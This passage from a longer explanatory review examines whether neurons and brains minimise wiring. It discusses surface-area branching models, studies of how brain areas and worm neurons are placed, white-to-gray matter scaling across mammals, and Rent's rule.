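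The model also predicts sprouts, which are thin branches that leave a straight, thicker tube at a right angle. This shape has the least surface area when two links at a junction are equally thick and the third has less than about 0.6 times their circumference. Bending the thick tube even slightly would add surface at the joint. In the older cylinder models, the angle approaches 90 degrees only as the side branch becomes vanishingly thin.

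Right-angle sprouts appeared in all six networks. Meng and colleagues found 4,003 in the human neurons, and 3,911 of them end in a synapse. That is 98%, although one figure caption gives 92%. The team identifies these sprouts as dendritic spines and concludes that neurons use them to reach neighbouring cells with little material.

### How strong is the case for surface area?

There is strong evidence that nerve cells do not minimise length alone, and it agrees with what Budd and colleagues found in cats by a different method. The evidence that nerve cells minimise surface area instead is weaker.

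Meng and colleagues count two splits as a single three-way split if the link between them is shorter than the fibre's radius. Under the Steiner solution, the distribution of distances between neighbouring splits should fall to zero at short distances, but they show that it does not. Side branches placed at random along a fibre would also leave some very short gaps, so minimising surface area is not the only possible explanation for this pattern. An indirect estimate of the merging ratio from the real networks averaged 0.67, reasonably near 0.83, but the individual values range from about 0.5 to 1.4.

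The right angles may also have a simpler explanation. If a dendrite is already in place, the shortest connection from it to a nearby axon is perpendicular, so adding spines one at a time with the least new wire would also produce right angles. The 98% figure mostly confirms that the sprouts are spines, which usually carry synapses whichever way they point. A more distinctive prediction is the sudden change from sprouting to ordinary branching at a particular thickness ratio. But Meng and colleagues chose the ratio in each network that gave the largest change in slope, which makes some change easy to find, and the change in slope was tiny in the tropical trees.

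It is also hard to tell whether the networks minimise surface area or volume. In simulations of thick tubes, separating a three-way split into two splits increased both. Meng and colleagues could not minimise volume with smooth joints, because their method works only for surfaces, so minimising volume may explain the same shapes. Minimising surface area does not account for all the extra wire either. Small pieces of the real networks were 20% (human neurons) to 35% (corals) longer than the Steiner solution for the same end points, partly because real fibres curve around obstacles, whereas the surface model predicts straight tubes away from the junctions.

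No journal appears to have published a formal reply by December 2026. Outside researchers had mixed reactions in Scientific American's *Does String Theory Explain the Wiring of the Brain?*. The neuroscientist Michael Winding found it "genuinely interesting" to consider the resources needed to build a nerve cell's surface, since neuroscientists usually consider the surface's effect on electrical signals. Vijay Balasubramanian, who works on both string theory and the brain, thought it was too early to call the work revolutionary.

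Dehghani (2026), in *Field closure, ice neurons, and when a dendrite is a motif*, observes that the dark channels in a frozen pond can look much like neurons, because an advancing front is unstable and breaks into branches. Similar branching statistics may therefore come from similar growth physics, even when the functions differ. Natural selection for construction that uses few resources could explain a pattern shared by corals, arteries and neurons, but so could the mechanics of growth.

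Neurons therefore do not simply minimise length, and may minimise a mixture of surface, volume and delay. They still economise on wire, since real axons use a tiny fraction of what a random tree or a star would need. Length is also a good approximation wherever fibres are thin compared with the distances between branch points, because there the surface model gives nearly the same answer as the Steiner problem. A 5-centimetre axon that is 1 micrometre thick is 50,000 times as long as it is wide, so the shape of its junctions hardly affects where whole neurons and brain areas should sit.

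## Are neurons and brain areas placed to save wire?

Neurons and brain areas are arranged in ways that use much less wire than random arrangements would, but researchers have found arrangements that would use even less. Muscles, sense organs and the sizes of brain areas limit what can move, so it is harder to say how much of this further saving a living animal could achieve.

### Moving the parts or moving the wires

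Component placement is the problem of positioning connected parts to minimize total wire length while keeping the connections fixed. In rewiring, the parts stay where they are and the connections change.

Suppose four nodes, A, B, C and D, are in a row, one unit apart, and wires connect A to each of the others. The wires are 1, 2 and 3 units long, 6 in total. If only the nodes can move, swapping A with B reduces the total to 4, because A is then one unit from B and C and two units from D. No arrangement does better, since only two nodes can be next to A. If the nodes stay in place and the wires can move, three wires can join A to B, B to C and C to D, for a total of 3.

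Rewiring saves more wire here than moving the nodes, but it produces a different network. Two nodes are 1.5 steps apart on average in the original network, wherever the nodes are placed, and 1.67 steps apart in the rewired chain. So a network with the best possible placement can still contain more wire than it would after rewiring.

Four nodes have only 24 possible orders, but n parts have n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). A computer that checked a billion layouts per second would need about four days for 17 parts, 77 years for 20, and more than 10²⁹ years for 39. Component placement is NP-hard, which means no known method always finds the best layout quickly when there are many parts. Researchers therefore study a few parts, sample layouts at random, or use a search that improves a layout step by step but may not reach the best one.

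### Evidence that placement is close to optimal

The neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* form 11 clusters, called ganglia, along its body. In 1994 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak reported that a computer search of all 40 million or so possible orders of the ganglia found none that needed less wire than the real one.

Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues (2002), in *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout*, extended the work to cats and macaque monkeys. They had no good measurements of wire length in the cortex, so they counted connections between areas that do not share a border. A layout with fewer such connections has a lower "adjacency cost".

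With the surrounding areas held in place, fewer than one in a million alternative layouts of 17 macaque visual areas had a lower cost than the real one. For 20 areas of the cat's cortex, three of a billion random layouts had a lower cost. For 39 areas, Cherniak and colleagues drew 300 billion random layouts and found none better. The central 15 blocks of a computer chip, laid out by software to minimise wire length, ranked only about 1 in 700 on the same test.

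The ranks improved steadily as the team included more areas. Cherniak and colleagues call this the Size Law and expect it in any system where local losses allow a better overall result. A simpler explanation may be that the costs of random layouts tend to bunch more tightly around their average as the number of parts grows, so the same modest saving gives a better rank.

Klyachko and Stevens had reached a similar conclusion about 11 areas at the front of the macaque brain in *Connectivity optimization and the positioning of cortical areas* (2003). Of the many arrangements they examined, the real one needed the smallest volume of axons.

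Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006) predicted the positions of 279 neurons in the worm by calculating where along the body each should sit to minimise wiring cost, with the muscles and sense organs fixed in place. Most of the predicted positions were close to the real ones, though some were far off. The match was best when the cost of a connection was the square of its length.

*The Wiring Economy Principle* (Raj and Chen, 2011) used scans of 14 people to estimate the strength of the connections between 90 brain regions. Raj and Chen scattered the regions at random over two nested spheres, one for the cortex and one for deeper structures. An algorithm then moved the regions to reduce wiring cost, while a repelling force kept them apart. The lobes ended up in the right places relative to one another, although the order within each lobe varied. Raj and Chen conclude that the brain's connections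 determine its anatomy.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Raj and Chen acknowledge that scans of this kind miss long connections more often than short ones, so neighbouring regions look more strongly connected than they are. An algorithm that pulls strongly connected regions together will then recover some of the brain's layout from this error alone.

### Layouts that need less wire

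Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, used coordinates instead of adjacency. They studied 95 areas of the macaque cortex with 2,402 connections, and 277 worm neurons with 2,105. They searched for layouts with less wire using simulated annealing, which repeatedly picks three nodes at random and moves each into the next one's position. Early on, the method accepts some changes that add wire, which helps it escape layouts that no single small change can improve. Later it accepts mostly changes that save wire.

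The best layouts found by simulated annealing had 32% less wire than the actual layout for the macaque and 48% less for the worm. For 131 neurons near the worm's head, the saving was 49%. Simulated annealing may miss the best layout, so larger savings may be possible. Kaiser and Hilgetag also tried every swap of two nodes. No swap would save wire in an optimal layout, but 29% of the swaps in the macaque and 19% in the worm did.

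In the macaque, the search moved areas with many connections, such as the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain, closer to the areas they connect to. Areas with few connections moved to the edge.

In *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023) applied the method to scans of 280 young adults, with each brain divided into 82 regions. For every person, they found a layout that used less wire, 21.6% less on average.

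### A one-in-a-billion layout can still waste wire

Cherniak and colleagues ranked the real layout among random ones, whereas Kaiser and Hilgetag measured how far it was from the best layout they could find. A brain's layout can be better than nearly all random layouts and still be far from the best one found.

When Kaiser and Hilgetag randomly shuffled the positions of all 95 macaque brain areas, every arrangement they sampled needed at least 14% more wire than the real brain. A random shuffle moves nearly all the areas at once, so the many moves that add wire outweigh the few that would save it.

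Random layouts are also very similar in total length. On a scale from 0 for the shortest macaque layout found to 1 for the longest, they averaged 0.52 and typically varied by only 0.03. If their lengths follow a bell curve, as the adjacency costs of Cherniak and colleagues roughly did, a layout at 0.34 would be shorter than all but one in a billion random ones, yet still a third of the way from the shortest layout found to the longest.

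Cherniak and colleagues sampled 300 billion layouts of 39 cat brain areas and found none better than the real one. But the areas have about 10⁴⁶ possible layouts, so as many as 10³⁴ better ones could exist and the sample would still probably miss them all. When the team used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new layouts from the best of the previous ones, it quickly found layouts with a lower cost than the real one.

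Adjacency cost also misses much of the wasted wire. Two connected areas count as one violation whether they have a single area between them or lie on opposite sides of the brain. In 100,000 random layouts of the worm's ganglia, adjacency cost explained only 5% of the variation in wire length. The two measures did agree on the very best layouts, which is why Cherniak and colleagues used adjacency cost.

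The size of the units being rearranged explains more of the difference. The worm's 11 ganglia can be in the best possible order even if many neurons would need less wire in a different ganglion, which only a search that moves single neurons can reveal. In the macaque, Kaiser and Hilgetag reanalysed the 11 areas that Klyachko and Stevens had used and agreed that their placement was optimal. But when they included 18 areas from the same part of the brain, they found an arrangement that needed 10% less wire.

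Connection density also affects how much wire rearrangement can save. If every area were connected to every other, all arrangements would need the same amount of wire, because swapping two areas would only exchange their connections. Kaiser and Hilgetag's 18 frontal areas have 67% of all possible connections, compared with 27% for the whole macaque network, so moving them can save less. Hayward and colleagues found larger savings when they deleted weak connections from their human maps. Part of the gap between 48% in the worm and 21.6% in humans may therefore reflect the density of the maps rather than how well the parts are placed.

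### Which parts could really move?

Some swaps that a computer search allows would be impossible in an animal because the areas differ too much in size. For example, the search could swap the macaque's primary visual cortex, which covers about 1,200 square millimetres, with the lateral intraparietal area, which covers about 50. In a real brain, this would push all the areas around them out of position. Both teams therefore repeated their searches using only swaps between areas of similar size.

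The worm has a different restriction, because its sensory neurons tend to lie near sense organs and its motor neurons near muscles. Kaiser and Hilgetag let both kinds move anywhere. In *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, Gushchin and Tang (2015) held the sensory and motor neurons in place and moved only the 86 interneurons, which mainly connect other neurons.

| Network | What could move | Wire saved |
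|---|---|---|
| Macaque, 95 areas | Any area | 32% |
| Macaque, 95 areas | Areas within 5% of each other in surface size | 12.5% |
| Human, 82 regions | Any region, within its own hemisphere | 21.6% |
| Human, 82 regions | The same, for regions within 5% of each other in volume | 3.4% |
| Worm, 277 neurons | Any neuron | 48% |
| Worm, 279 neurons | 86 interneurons | 35% |
| Worm, 279 neurons | 71 interneurons, with 15 in the tail held in place | 12% |

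Realistic limits remove much, but not all, of the saving in all three species. The size limit is crude. It allowed only 4% of the possible swaps in the macaque, so it must have excluded some workable rearrangements along with the impossible ones.

The worm's last row needs more caution. Gushchin and Tang's algorithm moved 15 interneurons from the tail towards the head, each by more than 0.7 millimetres in an animal about 1.2 millimetres long. These neurons fitted worst, so holding them in place would reduce the saving whatever the reason for their position. SDQL is known to sense oxygen and DVA to sense stretching, which might explain why these two are in the tail. Gushchin and Tang predict that the other 13 have unidentified sensory or motor roles, a prediction that experiments could test.

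In *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2007), Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja separated the worm's neurons into optimal and non-optimal groups. They found that 84% of the neurons form a nearly optimal network, with a position error of only 5.4%. Some of this accuracy comes from excluding the neurons that fit badly. They propose looking for optimal parts of networks rather than expecting whole networks to be optimal.

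All of these savings depend on a simplified measure of wire. Gushchin and Tang, like Kaiser and Hilgetag, treated each connection in the worm as a separate straight line between cell bodies. These lines total 663 millimetres, or 2.4 millimetres per neuron, which is about twice the length of the worm. But most of the worm's neurons have unbranched fibres that form synapses with successive partners along their length, so a single stretch of fibre serves many connections. A layout that shortens the separate lines may not shorten the fibres by the same proportion. In humans, Hayward and colleagues found that fibre tracts were on average 78% longer than the straight lines in their calculation.

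### Length or length squared?

A neuron's best position can depend on the cost function, even if its connections stay the same. Suppose a neuron has two partners at position 0 and one at position 9. If cost is proportional to length, its best position is 0. If cost is proportional to length squared, its best position is 3, because squaring gives long connections more weight.

Chen, Hall and Chklovskii found that squared length predicted the worm's layout best, but Gushchin and Tang concluded the opposite. The best layout they calculated reduced total length by 35% and total squared length by 64%, so the real worm seemed closer to optimal for plain length. However, squaring exaggerates savings, since shortening every connection by 35% would reduce total squared length by 58%.

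Gushchin and Tang also compared the interneurons' real positions with the predicted ones. The error was 0.21 millimetres when the cost function was wire length and 0.32 when it was squared length. But the first figure is an ordinary average, while the second is the square root of the average squared distance, which gives large errors more weight. The distances they report imply that plain length would score at least 0.33 by the second measure, slightly worse than squared length. Their results therefore don't contradict the 2006 finding as clearly as Gushchin and Tang suggest, and the right cost function for the worm remains unknown.

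### What does the extra wire buy?

Kaiser and Hilgetag think the extra wire reduces the number of steps between nodes. To test this, they rewired each network using almost only the shortest possible connections, keeping every node in its real position. This removed up to 90% of the wire, but signals then had to pass through significantly more intermediate nodes. Each additional step can add delay and noise, and a single synapse often fails to pass on a signal.

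This is a good reason for a brain to have long connections, but it does not explain why the brain's parts are where they are. Moving a part does not change which parts are connected, so the number of steps between them stays the same. In the four-node example, swapping A with B saved a third of the wire and added no steps. Likewise, if the macaque's brain areas had been free to move, they could have been connected by the same routes with 32% less wire.

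Short routes are not a sign of careful design either, because networks with randomly placed connections also have them. Kaiser and Hilgetag scored the networks on a scale from 0, for the fewest possible steps, to 1, for the most. The real networks scored close to 0, and the random ones scored between 0.01 and 0.02. Almost any network with enough long connections would have had a similarly low score.

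Evolutionary history may explain some of the placement. Hayward and colleagues saved the most wire by moving regions of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. They point out that this lobe is evolutionarily old and may need long connections to reach the frontal lobe, which has changed more.

Hayward and colleagues also suggest that the real layout has a benefit of its own. Moving regions changes the lengths of their connections, and therefore the conduction delays, even if the number of steps stays the same. They simulated each brain as 82 oscillators, one for each region, that pull one another towards a common rhythm after a delay. They then measured metastability, which is how much the overall synchrony rises and falls over time. Many neuroscientists associate it with flexible thinking. With oscillators running at 60 cycles per second, metastability was lower in the wire-saving layout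 for 78% of the subjects, and the average drop was 20%.

The simulation is weak evidence about real brains. To compare the layouts at similar levels of synchrony, the team had to slow the signals or weaken the coupling in the rearranged brains. *The relationship between connectome structure and cognition* (Hayward, 2021), the thesis that preceded the paper, reports that the pattern of simulated activity correlated only weakly (about 0.13) with brain scans of the same people. The thesis also contains evidence that points the other way, since in a separate group of people, higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) was associated with a brain layout closer to the one that saves the most wire.

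## How does wiring grow as brains get bigger?

Larger brains have proportionally more white matter. A mammal species with ten times as much gray matter as another typically has 13 to 19 times as much white matter. Even with this extra wiring, a large cortex seems to be less densely connected than a small one.

### Deriving the exponent

Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared mammals from the pygmy shrew to the elephant. On logarithmic axes, the volumes of gray and white matter lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1.23. They derived a similar number from two assumptions:

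- Each square millimetre of cortex sends and receives the same total cross-section of long-range fibres in every species.
- The shape of the cortex keeps these fibres as short as possible on average, so their length grows only as fast as the width of the brain, which is the cube root of gray matter volume.

The volume of the fibres is their total cross-section times their average length. If W is white matter volume, G gray matter volume, S the surface area of the cortex and T its thickness, then

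W ∝ S · G^(1/3)

Since S equals G/T, this becomes

W ∝ G^(4/3) / T

The exponent would be 4/3 if the cortex had the same thickness in every species, but larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex. According to *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling* (Changizi, 2001), surface area grows as gray matter volume to the power 8/9, so thickness must grow as volume to the power 1/9. This lowers the exponent to 4/3 − 1/9, or about 1.22.

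When gray matter volume increases tenfold, the cortical surface becomes 7.7 times as large and the average fibre 2.15 times as long, so white matter volume becomes about 17 times as large. If the cortex stayed the same thickness, white matter volume would become 21.5 times as large. The ratio of white to gray matter rises by a factor of 1.7 with each tenfold increase in gray matter, so after four such increases it is more than eight times as high.

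The derivation uses only the total cross-section of the fibres. A square millimetre of cortex could send out many thin axons or a few thick ones and the exponent would be the same, so the exponent alone cannot show how many connections a large brain has. (A different derivation starts from the Rent exponent, which describes how the number of connections leaving a block grows with the size of the block.)

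### One law or several?

Later studies also found that white matter grows faster than gray matter, but their estimates of how much faster differ. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) covers 45 species of mammals. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* (Smaers, Schleicher and colleagues, 2010) covers 18 monkeys and apes. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) uses brain scans of 14 primates, including humans, and *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) also uses brain scans. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) compares the dissected brains of five rodents with those of nine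 primates and a tree shrew, a small mammal it groups with the primates.

| Study | Sample | Exponent | White matter for 10 times the gray matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sejnowski | Mammals, shrew to elephant | 1.23 | 17 times |
| Bush and Allman | 45 mammals | 1.28 | 19 times |
| Puxeddu and colleagues | 103 mammals | 1.16 | 14 times |
| Smaers and colleagues | 18 monkeys and apes | 1.18 | 15 times |
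| Ardesch and colleagues | 14 primates | 1.10 | 13 times |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | 9 primates and a tree shrew | 1.18 | 15 times |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | 5 rodents | 1.25 | 18 times |

Some of this spread is probably chance, since the confidence intervals of the three primate studies overlap. But over the range from mouse to human, the predictions from exponents of 1.10 and 1.28 differ by a factor of 4.6. Puxeddu and colleagues describe their result as close to 4/3, though for a tenfold increase in gray matter, an exponent of 4/3 predicts almost 50% more white matter than their fitted exponent of 1.16.

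Different groups of animals also lie on different lines, which a universal law would not allow. One hemisphere of a capybara, the largest rodent, has 16.9 cubic centimetres of gray matter and 5.0 of white matter. One hemisphere of a capuchin monkey has less gray matter, 13.5 cubic centimetres, but more white matter, 8.2. The paper *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared several groups of mammals and likewise found no universal relation. It also concluded that white matter volume is not optimised for wiring.

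Rodents and primates reach their similar exponents in different ways. In lines fitted to Ventura-Antunes and colleagues' primate data, surface area grows as gray matter volume to the power 0.88 and white matter per unit of surface grows as gray matter volume to the power 0.30, close to the derivation's 8/9 and 1/3. For rodents, these exponents are 0.74 and 0.52, so both cortical thickness and white matter per unit of surface grow faster than the derivation predicts. The two differences nearly cancel in the rodents' overall exponent of 1.25, which therefore seems to support the derivation even though rodents don't fit its assumptions. The rodent exponents are rough because they come from only five species, but they are far from the derived values.

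### Counting neurons instead of volume

Gray matter volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons because larger rodents have larger, less densely packed neurons, whereas neuron size hardly changes across primates. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues therefore related white matter to neuron counts. The counts came from breaking tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples.

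| Quantity | Exponent against neuron number, rodents | Exponent against neuron number, primates |
|---|---|---|
| Gray matter volume | 1.59 | 0.92 |
| White matter volume | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| Average axon length in white matter | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Average axon cross-section | 0.32 | about 0 |
| Share of neurons connected through white matter | about 0 | −0.16 |

Among rodents, a cortex with ten times as many neurons has about 100 times as much white matter, but among primates it has only 12 times as much. A capybara hemisphere has about 153 million cortical neurons and 5.0 cubic centimetres of white matter. A Goeldi's monkey hemisphere has slightly more neurons, 179 million, but only 1.4 cubic centimetres of white matter.

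The last two rows of the table are inferences, because the team did not trace or measure any axons. The reasoning for rodents has three steps:

1. Cells called oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, and the team assumes that each one covers a fixed length. The number of non-neuronal cells in the white matter then stands in for the total length of axon. It grows as neuron number to the power 1.69.
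2. White matter volume divided by total axon length gives the average cross-section. Its exponent is therefore 2.01 − 1.69 = 0.32.
3. Every axon in the white matter has to cross the boundary with the gray matter, so the area of that boundary is proportional to the number of axons times their cross-section. The area grows as the power 1.31. Subtracting 0.32 leaves 0.99, so the number of axons keeps pace with the number of neurons and the connected share stays constant.

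In primates, the area of the boundary between gray and white matter grows only as the number of neurons to the power 0.87, and axons hardly thicken, so the share of neurons connected through the white matter falls. That share scales with the number of neurons to the power −0.16, so ten times as many neurons would cut it by about 30%.

This decline is less certain than the difference in white matter volume. The team took the exponent for primate axon cross-section, 0.03, from an earlier calculation based on white matter mass. Applying the three steps to the primate volumes in the 2013 paper instead gives −0.085, which changes the exponent for the connected share to −0.04, almost no decline. The team also estimates that the connected share is about four times as high in rodents as in primates. That comparison holds only if a non-neuronal cell accounts for the same length of axon in both groups,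 but some of these cells do not make myelin.

### More white matter, fewer connections

A large brain could not keep the connection density of a small one. If a primate cortex had ten times as many neurons and each still connected to the same fraction of the others, the number of connections would rise a hundredfold. If each connection had its own axon and axons lengthened as the table shows, the total length of wire would rise about 160-fold, while primate white matter actually grows 12-fold. Changizi calculated that the percentage of neurons each neuron connects to falls as gray matter volume to the power −1/3, so a tenfold increase in gray matter cuts it by more than half. By the same calculation, any two neurons remain about two connections apart.

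Ardesch and colleagues looked for this thinning in primates whose cerebral volume ranged from 2.6 cubic centimetres in the Senegal galago to 905 in humans. White matter rises from 37% of that volume in the galago to 48% in humans. Yet they conclude that white matter does not keep pace with the cortex, because cortical surface area grows as white matter volume to the power 0.78, above the 2/3 expected if brains grew without changing shape.

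The figure of 0.78 still means that a larger brain has more white matter per square centimetre of cortex, but its fibres must also span longer distances. If average fibre length grows with the width of the cerebrum, the team's exponents imply that the cross-section of fibre per square centimetre of cortex falls by about 40% from galago to human. This would contradict Zhang and Sejnowski's derivation, which assumes that the cross-section is constant.

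The corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, allows a more direct check, because a scan through the middle of the brain shows its cross-section. Galagos have 1 square centimetre of callosum for every 90 square centimetres of cortical surface, chimpanzees have 1 for every 132, and humans have 1 for every 211.

Ardesch and colleagues also divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and mapped the connections between them. Connection density fell from 52% in the galago to between 31% and 37% in the great apes, including humans. Connections shorter than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of the total in the galago, 41% in chimpanzees and 60% in humans. When the team compared networks of equal density, larger brains had more steps on the paths between regions and more clustering.

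These network results depend on diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water and does not detect individual axons. Water diffuses more easily along fibres than across them, so a program follows the direction of strongest diffusion from one voxel (a small cube of scanned tissue) to the next and draws a line called a streamline. Where bundles cross or touch, the program can miss a real connection or produce a false one. It has more chances to make an error on long streamlines, which explains the method's bias towards short connections.

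Longer distances alone probably don't make this error severe enough for large brains to look sparsely connected. The voxels were 0.3 millimetres wide in the galago and 2 millimetres in humans, about the same fraction of the brain's width, so a streamline from one side to the other crosses a similar number of voxels in both. But a human voxel has about 300 times the volume and can mix many more bundles. The team also scanned the galago's brain after death, measuring diffusion in 128 directions, but scanned living humans in only 60. The decline in density is itself unsettled, since Puxeddu and colleagues note that an earlier study of the same collection of scans found overall connectivity to be constant across mammals.

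Researchers can estimate axon counts by combining streamline counts with microscope sections of the callosum, which show how many axons fit into a given area. A 2022 study used this method to estimate that the human cortex has almost 2.5 billion long-range axons, few of which join distant regions (reported in Neuroscience News, *Distant Regions of the Human Brain Are Wired Together*). The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so that is one long-range axon for every six or seven neurons.

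### The price of keeping signals on time

Longer axons also mean longer delays. At 5 metres per second, a signal takes 2 milliseconds to travel 1 centimetre, roughly the width of a mouse's brain, and 30 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres in a human brain. To cover the longer distance in 2 milliseconds, the signal would have to travel 15 times as fast. Signal speed in a myelinated axon is proportional to the axon's diameter, so the axon would have to be 15 times as thick. Its cross-section would be 225 times as large and, because it is also 15 times as long, its volume would be 3,375 times that of the mouse's axon.

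When gray matter grows tenfold, fibres become 2.15 times as long. Thickening all of them enough to keep conduction delays constant would multiply their cross-section by 4.6, so white matter would grow nearly 80-fold instead of 17-fold. The actual increase would be even larger, because the extra white matter would push the cortex outwards and lengthen the fibres again. A brain can avoid most of this growth by thickening only the axons for which timing matters most.

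Ventura-Antunes and colleagues estimate that the average delay grows with the number of neurons in both rodents and primates. Delay is an axon's length divided by its signal speed, and speed grows with the square root of the axon's cross-section, so the exponent for delay in rodents is 0.70 − 0.32/2, or 0.54. With ten times as many neurons, the average delay is 3.5 times as long. In primates the exponent is 0.19, and the delay is only about 1.6 times as long. Primate axons barely thicken, but they also lengthen much less than rodent axons, which the team attributes to the folding of the cortex. These delays depend on uncertain estimates of axon width, and the team did not measure signal speed.

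Wiring also uses energy. Wack (2026) calls the disproportionate growth of white matter a "geometric cost trap" and proposes that human neurons have fewer ion channels than expected because this frees energy for long-range connections. The unusually low channel density has been observed, but its link to white matter is still a hypothesis.

### Do larger brains divide the work between hemispheres?

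Some of the longest connections run between the hemispheres, so delay may affect them most. In 1994, Ringo and colleagues proposed that larger brains rely less on these connections and keep more processing within one hemisphere, which would lead the two hemispheres to specialise. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes the simulation behind the proposal. Ringo and colleagues used data on macaque connections to build artificial networks representing a small and a large brain, and trained them to tell patterns apart. After they removed the connections between the hemispheres, performance fell faster and further in the small-brain network. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it operates in evolution or development.

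Hänggi and colleagues tested the idea with diffusion MRI in 138 people, half of them women. Larger brains had more streamlines within hemispheres but only slightly more between them, and the ratio of between to within fell as brain size rose. The pattern held among men and women separately, so the sex difference in average brain size did not produce it. The ratio is more informative than the totals because the tracking program started 20 streamlines in every voxel, which would give a larger brain more streamlines even if its wiring were the same. But the ratio could also fall without a difference in wiring if the program lost more of the long streamlines between hemispheres in larger brains, and the team ran further analyses to check for such biases.

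The team also compared species by dividing the cross-sectional area of the callosum by the size of the whole brain. This is a poor test, because area grows more slowly than volume even when shape stays the same. If one brain had 1,000 times the volume of another and the same proportions, its ratio would be a tenth as large. Ardesch and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the area of the callosum with the area of the cortex, and they still find that the callosum grows more slowly.

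*Regional White Matter Scaling in the Human Brain*, which used scans of 2,391 people, found that larger brains have relatively more white matter at the front and back ends of the callosum. A rule that holds between species therefore need not hold between individuals. *Callosal fiber length scales with brain size*, a study of about 2,000 people, found that some callosal fibres lengthen less than expected from brain size and others lengthen more. This pattern is related to how much the functions of the connected regions differ between hemispheres. If delay drives specialisation, it may do so in particular pathways rather than across the whole callosum.

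Ardesch and colleagues compared the strength of connections in matching regions of the left and right hemispheres across species. They found larger differences in larger brains, as the hypothesis predicts. However, a difference in wiring is not itself a difference in function, and the correlation does not show that longer delays caused the difference in wiring.

The widest comparison, by Puxeddu and colleagues, only partly supports the hypothesis. They used scans of 201 animals with brains from 0.08 to about 1,600 cubic centimetres, and divided each brain into 200 regions. Larger brains have more compact modules with denser internal connections, and their longest connections more often join different modules. These trends all fit a shift towards local processing, but they are moderate, with correlations of about 0.35 to 0.6. They remained significant after the team allowed for shared descent,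 although some were weaker.

Hemispheric specialisation should also leave larger brains with fewer modules that span both hemispheres. Puxeddu and colleagues found no such trend (the correlation was 0.08), although larger brains did have fewer connections between hemispheres. They suggest that the organisation of the remaining connections compensates for the loss. Differences in scan time may also have hidden a real trend, since small brains were scanned for about 48 hours and large ones for about 25 minutes.

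## What does Rent's rule show about brains and computer chips?

The amount of long-range wire a network needs depends on how many connections leave each part of it. In computer chips, that number grows with the size of the part according to a power law called Rent's rule, and researchers have found similar power laws in nervous systems. The measured exponents suggest that average wire length has to rise as a brain grows, even if every part is placed to minimize wiring. But the exponents are uncertain, and the rule also holds in many networks that function nothing like a brain.

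### Counting the connections that leave a block

Rent's rule is

E = k·n^p

where n is the number of elements in a block of the network, E is the number of connections that leave the block, and k is the average number of connections per element. The power p, called the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1. E. F. Rent described the pattern in two internal memoranda at the computer company IBM in 1960, and Landman and Russo published it in 1971, according to Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2017), in *A method for validating Rent's rule for technological and biological networks*. The elements in IBM's case were logic gates, the basic switching units of a computer. If p is 0.75, a chip with 16 times as many gates needs 8 times as many pins, the contacts that carry signals on and off it. If the pins sit along the edge of a square chip, they have only 4 times as much room, a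 squeeze that also affects bandwidth between the chips of large AI systems.

Regular grids show what the exponent p means. In a long chain, two connections leave an unbroken stretch of any length, so p is 0. In a square grid, 4 connections leave a single element and 40 leave a square block of 100, so p is 1/2. In a cubic grid, 6 connections leave a single element and 600 leave a cubic block of 1,000, so p is 2/3. If elements were connected at random, almost all of a small block's connections would leave it, and p would be close to 1.

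For a grid with D dimensions, p = 1 − 1/D. Turning this around gives a dimension for any network that follows the rule:

D = 1/(1 − p)

This is the topological dimension, which describes the pattern of connections regardless of where the elements are. An exponent of 0.75 gives a dimension of 4, even if the network occupies three-dimensional space. The formula strictly gives an upper limit on the dimension, because a network can have a higher exponent than its dimension requires.

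Researchers measure the exponent in two ways. For the topological exponent, a program ignores the layout and splits the network roughly in half, then splits each half, and so on, cutting as few connections as it can each time. For the physical exponent, researchers place thousands of boxes of random size over the network's layout and count the elements inside each box and the connections that cross its boundary. In both cases, the exponent is the slope of the line on a log-log plot of crossing connections against elements.

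In theory, the physical exponent cannot be lower than the topological exponent, because the program has already searched for the blocks with the fewest outgoing connections. It also cannot be lower than the geometric limit, which is 2/3 in three dimensions and 1/2 in a plane. If a layout's physical exponent is close to the higher of the topological exponent and the geometric limit, the layout keeps connected elements about as near each other as the network allows.

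The rule always fails for the largest blocks. A block that contains the whole network has no outgoing connections, so the curve must bend down as blocks approach that size. Researchers therefore have to choose the largest block size to include when fitting the line, and that choice can change the estimated Rent exponent considerably.

### Why a dimension above three means longer wires

The surface area of a compact three-dimensional block of n elements grows as n^(2/3). If wires joined only neighbours, the number leaving the block would grow at the same rate. With an exponent of 0.75, a block of 1,000 elements has 178 times as many outgoing connections as a single element, compared with 100 times as many in a cubic grid with only neighbour connections. The extra connections must start deeper inside the block or end further outside it.

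The number of wires that cross each unit of surface grows as n^p divided by n^(2/3), or n^(p − 2/3). A wire can cross a surface only if it starts within its own length of that surface, so with evenly spaced elements, the number of crossings per unit of area is proportional to the average wire length. For blocks that make up a fixed share of a network of N elements, this gives

mean wire length ∝ N^(p − 2/3)

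measured in units of the spacing between elements. With p at 0.75, the power is 1/12, and a network a thousand times larger has wires about 1.8 times as long.

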